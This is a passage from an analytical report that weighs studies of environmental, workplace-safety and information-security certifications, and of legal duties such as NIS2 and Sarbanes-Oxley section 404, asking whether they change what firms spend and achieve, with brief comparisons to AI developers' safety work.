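ONAC accredits certifiers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the method is a larger problem. A group's share of total spending depends on how many establishments are in each group, how large they are and what they make. The report gives no estimate that holds size and sector constant, but its other figures for the Pacific region are enough to show how much this matters.

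| Pacific region, 2021 | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Establishments represented | 76 | 863 |
| Share of air and climate spending | 61% | 39% |
| Share of waste-management spending | 54% | 46% |
| Share of solid waste generated | 86% | 14% |

The shares of waste-management spending are calculated from the gap of 7.6 percentage points that ONAC reports, assuming the two groups' shares add up to 100%. On these figures, the average certified establishment spent about 13 times as much on waste management as the average uncertified one. But the certified establishments also produced 86% of the solid waste, and they spent only about a fifth as much per tonne as the others.

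That does not mean certified firms neglected their waste, since large plants may pay less per tonne or produce scrap they can sell. But certified firms come out far ahead or far behind depending on the denominator, so the raw shares are not evidence that certification raises spending.

The survey's design suggests that the certified establishments were larger than the uncertified ones. The statistics office included all the largest establishments and sampled the rest, so a small sampled establishment usually represents several others. In the Pacific region, the 76 certified establishments surveyed represent only themselves, while the 337 uncertified ones represent 863 in total. Nationally, each certified establishment represents 1.1 on average and each uncertified one 2.8. Most of the certified establishments were therefore probably large enough to be included automatically.

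The certified and uncertified plants also differ by industry. About 24% of the chemical plants in the comparison had a certificate, and 3% of the textile, clothing and footwear factories did. A chemical plant is likely to need more pollution equipment than a clothing factory, even without a certificate. A fairer comparison would match each certified plant with an uncertified one of similar size in the same industry.

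Small numbers also distort some of the results. ONAC reports that certified companies made all the investment in biodiversity in the Amazon-Orinoco region, and takes this as a sign of their interest in the rainforest. The survey covered only five certified and 19 uncertified establishments there, so a single project could have produced that result. Some other results favour uncertified establishments, which accounted for more of the biodiversity spending in the Eastern region and more of the waste-management spending in four of the eight sectors that ONAC compared.

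The same survey could support a better test, because another 154 establishments were implementing ISO 14001 in 2021. If they already spent as much as certified establishments of the same size and sector, selection would be the more likely explanation for much of the gap, as it was for profits in the Basque Country.

### Environmental costs in Vietnam

Ni and colleagues used a Vietnamese survey that recorded each firm's total cost of environmental protection for the year and whether it had an ISO 14001 certificate. With data from 2007 to 2009, they could have examined whether certified firms spent more, but they used the cost only to predict which firms would have a certificate, and found no significant relationship.

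The result may be weak because Ni and colleagues used each firm's total environmental spending. This amount mostly reflects the size of the firm, and a few very large spenders can dominate such a variable. Its standard deviation was about 62 times its mean. Ni and colleagues would have preferred environmental costs as a share of total costs, but the survey did not record total costs in those years. It did record turnover, so they could reasonably have used environmental spending as a share of turnover instead. Demirel and colleagues used a similar ratio in Britain to measure how strictly regulation affected each firm.

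Ni and colleagues estimated that certification raised the share of waste that firms treated by about 15 percentage points for air pollution, 39 for liquid waste and 15 for solid waste. Treatment costs money, so spending may have risen too, but the share can also rise when a firm produces less waste and treats the same amount as before.

The estimates look too large to take at face value. The average firm in the data treated only about 5% of its liquid waste. The researchers' correction for selection also made the estimated effects bigger. This would mean that firms with an unexplained tendency to seek certificates would, without certification, have treated less waste than similar firms. That is possible, but the Basque data show the opposite kind of selection.

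A more likely explanation is that the estimated effect of certification includes the effects of other factors. Ni and colleagues used environmental management systems and environmental protection departments to predict certification, but left both out of the equations for waste treatment. Either could lead a firm to treat more waste even without a certificate, as could compliance with regulations. The model therefore cannot distinguish the effect of certification from that of the management system, which about a third of the firms said they had.

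As a check, the researchers compared certified firms with uncertified ones that had a similar estimated probability of certification. The differences remained significant for air and liquid waste but not for solid waste. The study therefore offers some evidence that certified firms treated more of their waste, but it did not estimate how much they spent on treatment.

### Whether pollution fell

Studies of pollution are more common than studies of spending, and their results vary. Ni and colleagues cite two studies, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Turk (2009), that found lower pollution with ISO 14001. But Demirel and colleagues cite meta-analyses that suggest firms with voluntary environmental programmes perform no better than firms without them. Those reviews cover self-regulation in general, so they may understate the effect of a programme with regular outside audits.

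One of the more favourable results comes from South Korea, where Sam and Song (2022) found that ISO 14001 significantly reduced carbon emissions at certified manufacturers, according to ONAC's review of the research. They used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences whether a firm becomes certified but should not otherwise affect its emissions. If the factor was suitable, this method removes the selection effect. The result does not show whether the firms spent more to cut their emissions.

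Evidence from comparisons between countries is less consistent. Ofori and colleagues (2024), whose study ONAC also summarises, examined three groups of economies between 1999 and 2020. They found lower carbon emissions with ISO 14001 in the G7 countries and in the full sample, but not in the BRICS group of large emerging economies or in Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria and Turkey. Such comparisons are weak evidence of how certification affects a firm, because many other things influence a country's emissions. The difference between rich and emerging economies could reflect better audits, stricter laws or changes in industry that have little to do with either.

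Johnstone and Hallberg (2020), again in ONAC's summary, found from interviews and surveys that laws and the wish for legitimacy led small European firms to adopt ISO 14001, but that many of them then improved their internal procedures. This suggests that certification can lead to real changes even when a firm seeks it for its image. The findings rely on reports from owners and consultants, however, and both have reason to describe the project as worthwhile.

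Differences between countries may explain some of the disagreement. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) found that certified facilities in Japan reduced their use of natural resources more than uncertified ones, while certified facilities in the United States did not. According to ONAC, they attribute this to resources costing more in Japan because of taxes and climate commitments. If audits in both countries found the same leaking pipe, repairing it would pay for itself sooner in Japan.

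Certified facilities showed no significant reduction in air pollution in either country, probably because regulations already prescribed much of what firms had to do about it, leaving little for a voluntary system to add. Certification therefore seemed to work best where firms had both a financial reason to act and some freedom in how they did so. The Spanish results fit this pattern, since management systems there were particularly associated with investments that saved energy.

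AI developers have much of that freedom, but the financial reason applies to only part of their safety work. An audit saves them money if it uncovers duplicate tests, but they do not always pay for the harm a model causes to other people, with or without a certificate.

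## OHSAS 18001 and workplace injuries

Many employers must record workplace injuries or report them to an insurer, so researchers can count injuries more easily than they can measure pollution or safety spending. Most studies of safety certificates concern OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace health and safety that BSI published in 1999 with a group of certifiers from 15 countries. ISO published its successor, ISO 45001, in 2018, and neither standard sets a maximum injury rate.

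### Certified workplaces in the United States

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects from individual workplaces. Workplace data suit this question because a company may certify only some of its sites, and company-wide figures could hide an improvement at those sites.

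The researchers chose comparison workplaces using propensity scores, which are estimated probabilities of certification like those Ni and colleagues used for their check in Vietnam. Michael Toffel explains in BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* that the team matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one. They compared injury trends over several years before and after certification. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces.

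Viswanathan and colleagues found that certified workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones even before certification, which is a selection effect. They also estimate that certification reduced cases by a further 20%. Suppose a certified workplace started with 8 cases a year and its uncertified match with 10. If cases at the uncertified workplace fell to 9, the same 10% decline would bring the certified one to 7.2, and certification would reduce that to about 5.8. The certified workplace would then have 36% fewer cases than its match, but a buyer who attributed the whole gap to certification would overstate its effect.

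The 20% is an average, so a buyer can infer little from it about any one supplier. At a workplace with ten cases a year, 20% is two cases, while chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about three. Even with 300 certified workplaces, a few with many injuries can shift the average, so the true effect could be noticeably larger or smaller.

BSI, which sells certification, overstates the research when it claims that the benefits of such a standard were conclusively proved. Matching can only account for characteristics that researchers observe, so a new plant manager, for example, may have brought in both the certificate and safer machines. Plants applying after unusually good years is a less likely explanation for the apparent benefit, since their injuries would then tend to rise again and make certification look less effective than it was.

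Employers' records also miss many injuries. The BLS estimates that its survey captures between 40% and 70% of them, according to congressional testimony by David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator. If a workplace recorded 60% of its injuries before certification and 48% afterwards, its recorded cases would fall by 20% even if the number of injuries stayed the same. A manager who has set a target for fewer injuries has some reason to leave out doubtful cases. But certification can also improve record-keeping, in which case injuries would have fallen by more than the records show.

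Firms can also make injuries look less serious by giving injured workers lighter duties instead of time off. This would increase cases involving a job transfer or restricted work, but Viswanathan and colleagues found that certification reduced those cases by 24%, so this kind of relabelling is unlikely to explain their result.

### Accidents at Spanish firms

Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) conclude in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* that certification is only loosely related to better safety. They used a Spanish government survey, published in 2010, in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 firms about certification and about accidents in the previous two years.

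Certified firms reported 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 62 at other firms, and 0.8 serious accidents, compared with 1.3. Neither difference was statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for sector and size, certification was significantly associated with fewer minor accidents. However, certification, sector and size together explained only 4.8% of the variation between firms, and certification alone explained about 0.1%.

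These percentages may make the relationship look weaker than it is. Accident rates vary a lot by chance, especially at small firms, so even a useful safety measure would explain little of the variation. The gap in minor accidents was 13%, which is smaller than the American estimate but not trivial. The greater weakness is that the survey covered each firm only once, so it cannot show whether accidents fell after certification.

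Certificates were more common in dangerous sectors. Across 51 subsectors, the share of certified firms had a correlation of about 0.6 with the rates of both minor and serious accidents. The American finding that safer workplaces are more likely to certify can still hold within a sector. Customers and regulators may press a construction company harder than a school to show that it manages safety, and the safer construction companies may be the ones that get certified.

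| Sector in Spain | Firms certified | Minor accidents per 1,000 employees, certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 45% | 105 | 186 |
| Metal | 42% | 102 | 120 |
| Trade and hospitality | 38% | 22 | 31 |
| Extraction and some manufacturing | 37% | 96 | 64 |
| Public administration and education | 29% | 18 | 18 |

Construction was the only sector in the table with a statistically significant difference. Certified construction firms were also larger, and larger firms in the survey tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee, so size may explain part of the difference.

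The survey also found more deaths per employee at certified firms, but this result is sensitive to a few deaths at small firms. It compares averages of individual firms' death rates, so one death at a firm with five employees counts as 200 per 1,000 employees. Five such deaths among the 1,898 certified firms would produce nearly the whole gap.

It is also doubtful that all 1,898 firms, 37% of the sample, held an OHSAS 18001 certificate. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) cites figures from the group behind the standard that put the worldwide total at only 56,251 certificates in 2009. Large firms were overrepresented in the Spanish sample, but more than a quarter of the firms had fewer than ten employees. Some managers may have counted other safety systems as OHSAS 18001, although the researchers say they checked answers against outside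 data where possible. Such mistakes would make certified and uncertified firms look more alike than they were.

### Safety violations at listed manufacturers

Lo and colleagues studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges and reported that certification improved safety. They measured safety by violations of safety regulations per 10,000 employees, not by injuries. Recorded violations depend on where inspectors go and what they look for. Some rules concern training and records, so a firm could also reduce its violations by keeping better documents.

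Lo and colleagues chose a good baseline, two years before certification, because firms usually take 6 to 18 months to prepare. They compared the change in each firm's violation rate with the change in the median rate of other firms in the same industry that had similar profitability and between half and twice its assets. Between the baseline and the year of certification, safety at certified firms improved significantly compared with the others.

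But the certified firms had little room to improve. Two years before certification, they had 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.641 in their industries. At that rate, a firm with 10,000 employees would have a violation about once every 11 years. The study allowed for this selection effect by using comparison firms with similarly low rates, but a statistically significant change from such a low rate may be very small in practice.

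The study also counts a firm as certified from its first certificate, even if that certificate covers one site among many. That site could be abroad, where US inspectors would not record violations. Lo and colleagues argue that the improvement rules out the possibility that certification was only ceremonial, but their data are not tied closely enough to the certified workplaces to support such a strong claim.

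### Certificates of Recognition in Canada

Several Canadian provinces have a Certificate of Recognition (COR) programme, which certifies firms that set up a safety management system and pass an audit. COR is separate from OHSAS 18001, but it is useful to researchers because provincial insurers hold injury claims for both certified and uncertified firms.

In Ontario, Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 certified firms with 310 uncertified ones and compared changes in their injury rates between 2009 and 2020. They report the results as incidence rate ratios:

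$$IRR = \frac{\text{rate after} \,/\, \text{rate before, certified firms}}{\text{rate after} \,/\, \text{rate before, uncertified firms}}$$

A ratio of 1 means injury rates changed by the same proportion in both groups. For injuries that led to time off work, the ratio was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.84), so the rate at certified firms fell about 28% further. For injuries without time off, the ratio was 1.00 (0.92 to 1.08).

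Certified firms may have prevented mainly serious injuries, or they may have found light work for injured employees who would otherwise have stayed at home. A rough calculation suggests that light work alone does not explain the result. If a group of firms had 100 injuries with time off and 200 without, moving 28 from the first category to the second would increase injuries without time off by 14%, which is outside the confidence interval. The rate of high-impact injuries, which are harder to reclassify, also fell by about 20%, although the interval runs from 3% to 34%.

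Reclassification may explain more of the result in Alberta, where McLeod and Macpherson (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification*, matched 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 uncertified ones. Injuries with time off fell 14% further at certified firms, but disabling injuries fell only 3% further. Alberta also counts an injury as disabling if the employee keeps working on modified duties. If half of all disabling injuries had involved time off, a 14% fall in those alone would have reduced the total by 7%, so a 3% fall would mean that cases with modified duties rose by about 8% relative to uncertified firms.

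Lighter duties may benefit the worker and the firm, but they do not make the workplace safer. The Alberta study is by far the largest of this group, so the small effect it found on disabling injuries is a good reason not to treat 20% or 28% as typical.

British Columbia's COR programme gave similar results. *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* (Institute for Work & Health, 2016) reports that certified firms there had 12% to 17% lower rates of serious injuries involving time off work between 2005 and 2012, but no fewer claims for health care alone. Audit scores also seem informative. In the Institute's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates*, Chris McLeod reports that injury rates differed between certified firms with high and low audit scores, a difference buyers can't see from the certificate alone.

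### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree about whether these systems work. The review *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions* cites 12 works that found a positive effect of certified or other voluntary systems and 10 that found no clear effect. Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. The same change in a workplace can affect employers' own injury records, insurance claims, managers' recollections and inspectors' reports differently.

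Simple comparisons can also show very large differences. *Enhancing OSH Performance* compares the published injury rates of 100 large organisations, without matching them by industry. Certified organisations recorded 2.29 injuries per million hours worked, against 10.4 at the others. The rates for injuries with time off were much closer, at 1.16 and 2.21. About half of the recorded injuries at certified organisations therefore led to time off, compared with a fifth at the others. Certified organisations may have been especially good at preventing minor injuries, but they may also have left more of them unrecorded.

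Results vary more consistently with firm size. In Ontario, COR had no effect at small firms, and in Alberta the version for small employers was less effective than the standard one. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) followed 1,680 firms for four years in a newer Ontario programme, which the province's insurer launched shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, and found a similar pattern. Excluding COVID-19 claims, injuries requiring time off work fell 8% further at larger participating firms than at similar firms outside the programme, while smaller firms showed no clear reduction. Large firms may have more staff to carry out the procedures, or enough injuries for an improvement to show up in the data.

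The sectors that benefit vary too much to generalise safely from any one of them. Transportation firms showed some of the largest effects in Alberta, but McLeod (2019) found no effect for transportation in British Columbia. Ontario's COR programme appeared to work only in construction, and the researchers warn that unmeasured selection could explain even that result. In the newer Ontario programme, manufacturers improved but construction companies did not.

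National rules probably matter too. European Union law already requires employers to assess risks and take preventive measures, so a Spanish firm has to do much of the work whether or not it seeks certification. US federal law has detailed rules for particular hazards but no general requirement to run a safety management programme. Certification could therefore lead to more new work at an American factory. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

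Together, the studies make it plausible that certification reduces recorded injuries at larger firms. The American workplace study and the Canadian ones deserve the most weight because they compare changes over time in similar groups.

### What fewer injuries imply about spending

Even if the whole 20% reduction in the American study is real, it does not show that the certified workplaces spent more on safety. A factory that buys guards for its machines does spend more, but it may prevent as many injuries for almost nothing by moving a forklift route away from a walkway. And if recorded injuries fall because employees stop reporting them, safety spending may not have changed.

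Financial results cannot show whether certification changes what firms spend on safety. Lo and colleagues describe two competing theories. In one, safety work takes time away from production, so productivity should fall as safety improves. In the other, the control and attention that prevent accidents also make production more efficient. They found that productivity and profitability both rose after certification, which fits the second theory better. But these are company-wide figures, and a firm can spend more on safety while its profits rise for other reasons.

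Inferring spending from outcomes would be even harder at AI developers. A workplace injury usually happens where the employer can see it and may lead to an insurance claim. If a model gives a customer's employee dangerous advice, the developer may never hear about it.

Direct evidence on the resources firms devote to safety is scarce. No study appears to compare certified firms' safety budgets, safety staff or training hours, before and after OHSAS 18001 or ISO 45001 certification, with those of similar uncertified firms.

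*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) matched 652 certified Korean manufacturing workplaces with 652 uncertified ones in a 2021 survey. Safety representatives at certified workplaces gave higher ratings to management's leadership on safety, workers' participation and an index of ten everyday practices. One of the ten was whether employees had ample opportunities for safety training, but the data don't include how much training they received. The index averaged 4.60 out of 5 at certified workplaces and 4.52 at the others. This difference is small, and the raters were often responsible for what they were rating.

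Joo and Baek found no significant difference in injuries between certified and uncertified workplaces. The averages imply about 155 injured workers a year at the certified workplaces and 213 at the others, but with so few injuries, this 27% gap could be due to chance. The study also could not show whether certification leads firms to set up safety departments, because the researchers matched workplaces on whether they had one.

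*Developing a global occupational health and safety management system model* describes a Japanese company's factory that added a health and safety officer to its manufacturing department around the time of its OHSAS 18001 certification in 2015. The officer reviewed health checks for employees in hazardous work, and the site scored better in a later audit. Certification may not have caused these changes, because the company was also introducing practices from its factories in Japan and there was no comparison factory.

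### What safety systems cost in Poland

The most detailed spending figures come from Jan Rzepecki's *Koszty i korzyści wdrażania systemów zarządzania bezpieczeństwem i higieną pracy w przedsiębiorstwach* (2006), a study of the costs and benefits of safety management systems at 17 Polish firms. Most of the firms followed a Polish standard, PN-N-18001, and some also used OHSAS 18001. Rzepecki asked what they spent on setting up and running the system, and at some firms he also collected the cost of prevention that the law required regardless.

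Setting up a safety management system cost an average of about 188,000 zloty at the 14 firms with usable figures. Administration accounted for half of this, training for almost a quarter, and external audits and certification for only 10%. Running the system cost an average of 168,000 zloty a year at 13 firms. Administration, including the pay of the person in charge and their unit, took 58% of that. Monitoring working conditions, assessing risks, carrying out safety plans and investigating accidents together took about 7%. Firms may have counted most of their work on hazards as legally required prevention rather than as a cost of the system, so the low share does not mean they neglected it.

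Rzepecki could compare the two kinds of spending at five firms:

| Polish firm | Yearly cost of the system per employee (zloty) | Legally required prevention per employee (zloty) | System cost relative to prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal ore mine | 99 | 6,553 | 1.5% |
| Engine and turbine maker | 167 | 3,516 | 5% |
| Electrical equipment maker | 187 | 572 | 33% |
| Electricity company | 28 | 5,527 | 0.5% |
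| Heating company | 534 | 3,050 | 18% |
| All five | 94 | 5,329 | 1.8% |

Overall, the system added less than 2% to what these firms already spent on prevention. The increase was much higher at the electrical equipment maker, mainly because its prevention budget was small. A firm that reports a large percentage increase in safety spending after certification may have had a small budget to begin with.

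Some firms offset the cost of the system through lower accident insurance contributions. At two firms, the savings covered 42% to 53% of the yearly cost, and at a third they were several times the yearly cost. Such discounts reward firms for preventing accidents, but they also give firms a reason not to report accidents.

Rzepecki had no earlier budgets or comparison firms, so the figures do not show whether the systems changed the larger prevention budgets. If an audit had led the five firms to spend just 10% more on equipment, protective clothing and other prevention, the increase would have been about 533 zloty per employee, nearly six times the cost of running the system.

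## Security and financial controls: voluntary certificates compared with legal duties

The Polish firms set up their safety systems by choice, but the law required most of their spending on prevention. In information security and financial reporting, researchers can examine voluntary standards and legal duties separately. Certification to ISO/IEC 27001 is voluntary, while the European Union's network and information security rules and section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act are legal duties. Yearly surveys track security budgets under the European rules, and section 404 included a size threshold that lets researchers get closer to an experiment than any of the certification studies.

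### Share prices after ISO/IEC 27001 certification

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 share a template, and both use a list of controls in an annex and a statement of applicability. Companies have been able to get certified to ISO/IEC 27001 since 2005, long enough to study their budgets before and after certification. But no study appears to compare certified firms' security budgets over time with those of similar uncertified firms.

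Several studies look at share prices instead. An event study estimates how much a share rose or fell beyond what the market's movement would predict, usually in this way:

$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i R_{mt})$$

Here *R*ᵢₜ is the return on company *i*'s shares on day *t*, and *R*ₘₜ is the return on the market. The researchers estimate *α* and *β* from an earlier period to learn how the share normally moves. If a share that usually follows the market exactly rises by 1.5% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return *AR* is 0.5%.

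*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examines 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Abnormal returns were positive and statistically significant on average, and they varied with industry, company size and certification date. The study treats a certificate as evidence that a company is committed to a robust security programme, but a study of budgets would have to test that link. Investors may have expected the certificate to bring in customers, in which case the share price could rise just as much at a company that passed the audit without hiring anyone.

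*The stock market impact of information security* (2019) also covers Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that has fewer controls than ISO/IEC 27001 and that suppliers need for some government contracts. ISO/IEC 27001 is not a condition of bidding, so comparing the two could help separate the value of access to contracts from the value of the certificate itself. The study counts only certificates that companies had received, not announcements of plans. But it measures what investors thought a certificate was worth, and investors rarely see a company's security budget.

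*The economic value of accredited management systems certification report* (2026), from Britain's accreditation service, UKAS, uses matched firms and difference-in-differences to estimate how a firm's first certificate affects its revenue and labour productivity. It finds that certification is strongly associated with these outcomes but has only modest causal effects in the short run. Neither result concerns spending on security. UKAS has an interest in the value of accredited certificates, so its finding of a modest causal effect is more persuasive than the strong association.

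### What European organisations spend on security

The EU adopted its first directive on network and information security, known as NIS, in 2016. NIS2 replaced it in October 2024, with stricter requirements that cover more sectors. Parts of NIS2 resemble a management-system standard. For example, an organisation's management must approve its measures against cyber risk and attend training. But unlike certification, which is voluntary, NIS2 is binding on every organisation it covers.

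ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveys organisations about their security budgets every year. The latest edition, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), used telephone interviews with 1,080 professionals, mostly senior staff who knew their organisation's security budget. The organisations came from all 27 member states and from the sectors that NIS2 treats as highly critical, such as energy, banking, health and transport. Large enterprises made up 83% of the sample.

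The interviewers asked for estimated spending on information security in 2024, including hardware, software, employees, contractors and outsourcing. Philippou and colleagues print the question in a companion document. The median organisation spent €1.5 million, or 9% of its IT budget. Interviewees could give ballpark figures, and nobody appears to have checked them against accounts.

The results since 2020 are as follows:

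| Year of spending | Security share of IT spending, median | Security share of IT spending, average | Security share of IT staff, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.7% | 8.8% | 13.0% |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 2022 | 7.1% | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | 9.0% | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| 2024 | 9.0% | 9.3% | 10.6% |

Between 2021 and 2024, the median share of IT spending that went to security rose by about a third, while the share of IT staff who worked on security fell every year. Whether organisations appeared to be putting more effort into security therefore depends on which measure is used.

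Philippou and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to IT teams growing faster than security teams. They also suggest that organisations are spending more of their security budgets on technology and outside services. If a hospital replaces three security analysts with a monitoring contract, its security staff share falls even if the contractor does the same work. Measuring an AI developer's safety share by staff would likewise leave out any outside evaluators it paid to test its models.

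A share of spending can also change because the total changes. An organisation that keeps its security budget at €1.5 million but cuts its IT budget from €20 million to €16 million raises its security share from 7.5% to 9.4%.

The choice of sample matters even more. *NIS Investments 2024* (Drougkas, Komzaite and colleagues, 2024) puts security's average share of IT spending in 2023 at 9.6%, but it also cites data from Gartner, a research firm, that put the EU average at 5.6%. The difference of four percentage points is twice as large as any yearly change in the table.

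### Why the trend does not isolate the law

The median share rose most in 2023, by 1.9 percentage points. This was before NIS2 replaced the earlier directive in October 2024, but the EU had adopted NIS2 in December 2022, and some organisations may have started preparing early.

A change in the sample more likely explains much of the increase. For the 2024 edition, which collected the 2023 figures, ENISA added sectors that the first directive had not covered, including waste water, space, public administration and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These sectors spent a larger share on security than the existing ones. For example, if organisations in the old sectors spend 8% on average, those in the new sectors spend 11%, and a third of the new sample comes from the new sectors, the overall average rises from 8% to 9% without any organisation changing its budget.

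In 2023, organisations already subject to the law spent a smaller share of their IT budgets on security than organisations not yet subject to it. This single-year comparison doesn't show that the law reduced security spending, because the sectors already differed in their work and IT budgets before NIS2.

The sample also changed between earlier editions. The first, ENISA's *NIS Investments Report 2020* (2020), covered 251 organisations in five countries. A year later, the survey covered 947 organisations in all 27 EU member states. The 2024 edition covered 1,350, with 50 per country, and included manufacturers, which the 2025 edition left out. Philippou and colleagues try to recruit similar organisations each year, but participation is voluntary and most of the organisations differ from one edition to the next.

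Industrial Cyber's *ENISA reports on cybersecurity investments, impact of NIS directive* notes that the COVID-19 pandemic may also have contributed to the fall in security's share of IT budgets from 7.7% to 6.7%. An organisation that bought hundreds of laptops for home working, for example, would have increased its IT budget and so reduced the share spent on security.

A difference-in-differences estimate would need similar organisations that the law does not cover. The Gartner data that Drougkas and colleagues cite allow a rough attempt. From 2022 to 2023, the average security share rose from 5.1% to 5.6% in the EU and from 6.4% to 6.7% in North America, but fell from 6.3% to 6.1% in Asia-Pacific. The EU's share therefore rose by 0.2 points relative to North America and by 0.7 points relative to Asia-Pacific. There is no good reason to assume that either region shows what European organisations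 would have done without the new directive, so the estimate depends mostly on which region the researcher picks.

### What organisations report about NIS and NIS2

Researchers can also ask organisations directly whether a law changed their budgets. According to ENISA's *Cybersecurity Spending* (2021), 67% of the 947 organisations surveyed needed additional money to implement the first NIS directive. Before NIS2 took effect, Drougkas and colleagues asked organisations how they would pay for it. Of those that answered, 34% expected a permanent increase in their security budget, 14% expected a one-off investment, 38% needed no additional budget, and 14% would be unable to ask for additional budget.

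This is more direct evidence of an effect on spending than any study of ISO/IEC 27001 offers, and it suggests that the effect is far from universal. But the survey does not give the size of the increases, and expectations are not always reliable. Only 12% of organisations in the survey expected to need no additional staff for NIS2. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least a quarter expected to need more staff but no more money. Some may have planned to move employees or money from other work, in which case total spending would not rise.

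A year later, Philippou and colleagues found that 33% of organisations planned to hire security staff in the next 12 months, 24% planned to train existing staff instead, and 38% planned to keep staffing as it was. The samples differ, but hiring plans look more modest than the needs organisations had reported. A shortage of candidates may partly explain this, since 45% said that difficulty finding people with the right skills was a barrier.

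Philippou and colleagues also report that 70% of organisations named legal compliance as the main driver of their security investment, but respondents could choose up to three drivers. The 70% could therefore include organisations that were mainly worried about ransomware and chose compliance as their third answer.

When asked what their investments had achieved, 45% of organisations mentioned better compliance, 41% better identification and mitigation of risks, and 35% faster detection of incidents. Only 4% had seen no measurable improvement yet. These answers came largely from the people responsible for the spending, so they are weak evidence that security improved.

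Patching is a more concrete measure. When a supplier publishes a fix for a serious flaw, attackers can exploit the flaw at any organisation that has not installed the fix. In the 2022 edition of the survey, 56% of organisations took at least a month to install patches. In 2025, 63% took a month or more to install critical patches on critical systems, and 28% took more than three months. Meanwhile, the median security share rose from 6.7% to 9.0%. Changes in the sample could explain both the slower patching and the higher spending, but there is no sign in these figures that the larger share led to faster patching.

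The law also creates demand for voluntary certificates. NIS2 requires organisations to manage the risks that come from their suppliers, and 63% of those in the 2025 survey require suppliers to follow security standards and hold certifications. A software company may therefore need an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to keep a customer that is subject to NIS2, even if the law does not require the company itself to have one.

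Customers may be relying on these certificates too much. Among the surveyed companies that manage IT for other organisations, 45% took more than three months to install critical patches, and 43% had not tested their security in the past year. ENISA breaks down the survey results by country, sector and size, so readers cannot tell whether certified suppliers did better. If ENISA also asked organisations whether they held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and when they got it, researchers could compare the budgets and patching of certified and uncertified organisations in the same sector.

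Official scores for national policy look much better. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that member states average 90 out of 100 for supply-chain management by critical organisations in the latest EU Cybersecurity Index. In the survey, however, 37% of organisations named supply-chain risk among the hardest parts of NIS2 to implement. A country can score well because its organisations have the right policies, even while many of their suppliers remain slow to install patches.

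### Section 404 and the 75-million-dollar threshold

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Section 404 concerns the controls that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. For example, a company might bar the employee who enters a payment from approving it. Section 404(a) requires management to assess these controls every year and report whether they are effective. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to sign a statement, called an attestation, on whether that assessment is correct.

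Like a management-system audit, the legal duty concerns how a company controls its work. But the company cannot choose a narrow scope, such as one product line, and it must publish the result.

US companies could delay complying with section 404 if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this rule to separate the law's effects from everything else affecting companies at the time.

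A company with a float of $76 million is probably very similar to one with a float of $74 million. The two have similar numbers of employees and similar investors, and they face the same economy. If the first has to comply and the second does not, a sudden difference in their audit fees or accounts is probably due to the law. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It estimates the jump in an outcome *Y*, such as audit fees, at the threshold *c*:

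$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \;-\; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

*X* is the company's float and *c* is $75 million. The first term is the average outcome for companies just above the threshold, and the second is the average for companies just below it. Audit fees normally rise with company size, but without the law there would be no reason for them to jump at exactly $75 million.

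Unlike the matched comparisons in the injury studies, this design does not require researchers to observe every relevant characteristic. Management's attitude, for example, should be about the same on both sides of the threshold, so it cannot explain a jump there.

Iliev found that section 404 led companies to report more conservative earnings and imposed real costs on them. On balance, compliance reduced the market value of small firms. This is strong evidence that a legal duty to assess and audit controls can change companies' spending and behavior.

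Iliev also used a second threshold. Foreign companies with a float below $700 million had to assess their controls but could delay the auditor's attestation. Comparing companies above and below this threshold can help separate the effect of the outside audit from the effect of management's own assessment, much as the British environmental survey separated certified systems from uncertified ones.

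The estimates apply only to companies near the thresholds. A duty that is expensive for a company worth $75 million may hardly affect one worth $75 billion. Companies below the threshold had only received a delay, so investors probably expected them to pay the costs later. If their share prices reflected those future costs, the comparison understates how much the law reduced market value.

A more serious problem arises if companies can choose their side of the threshold. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* finds that companies near the threshold temporarily reduced their market value in the quarters when the float was measured. Some did so by reporting lower earnings, and there is some evidence that insider trading also contributed. Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to avoid the law this way.

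Such avoidance brings back the selection effect that the threshold was supposed to remove. Companies that expected compliance to be expensive had the most reason to stay below the threshold, so those just above it may have had lower costs than average. Share prices could bias the comparison in the other direction. If a company pushed its price down to avoid the law and the price then recovered, companies below the threshold would seem to do better than those that complied.

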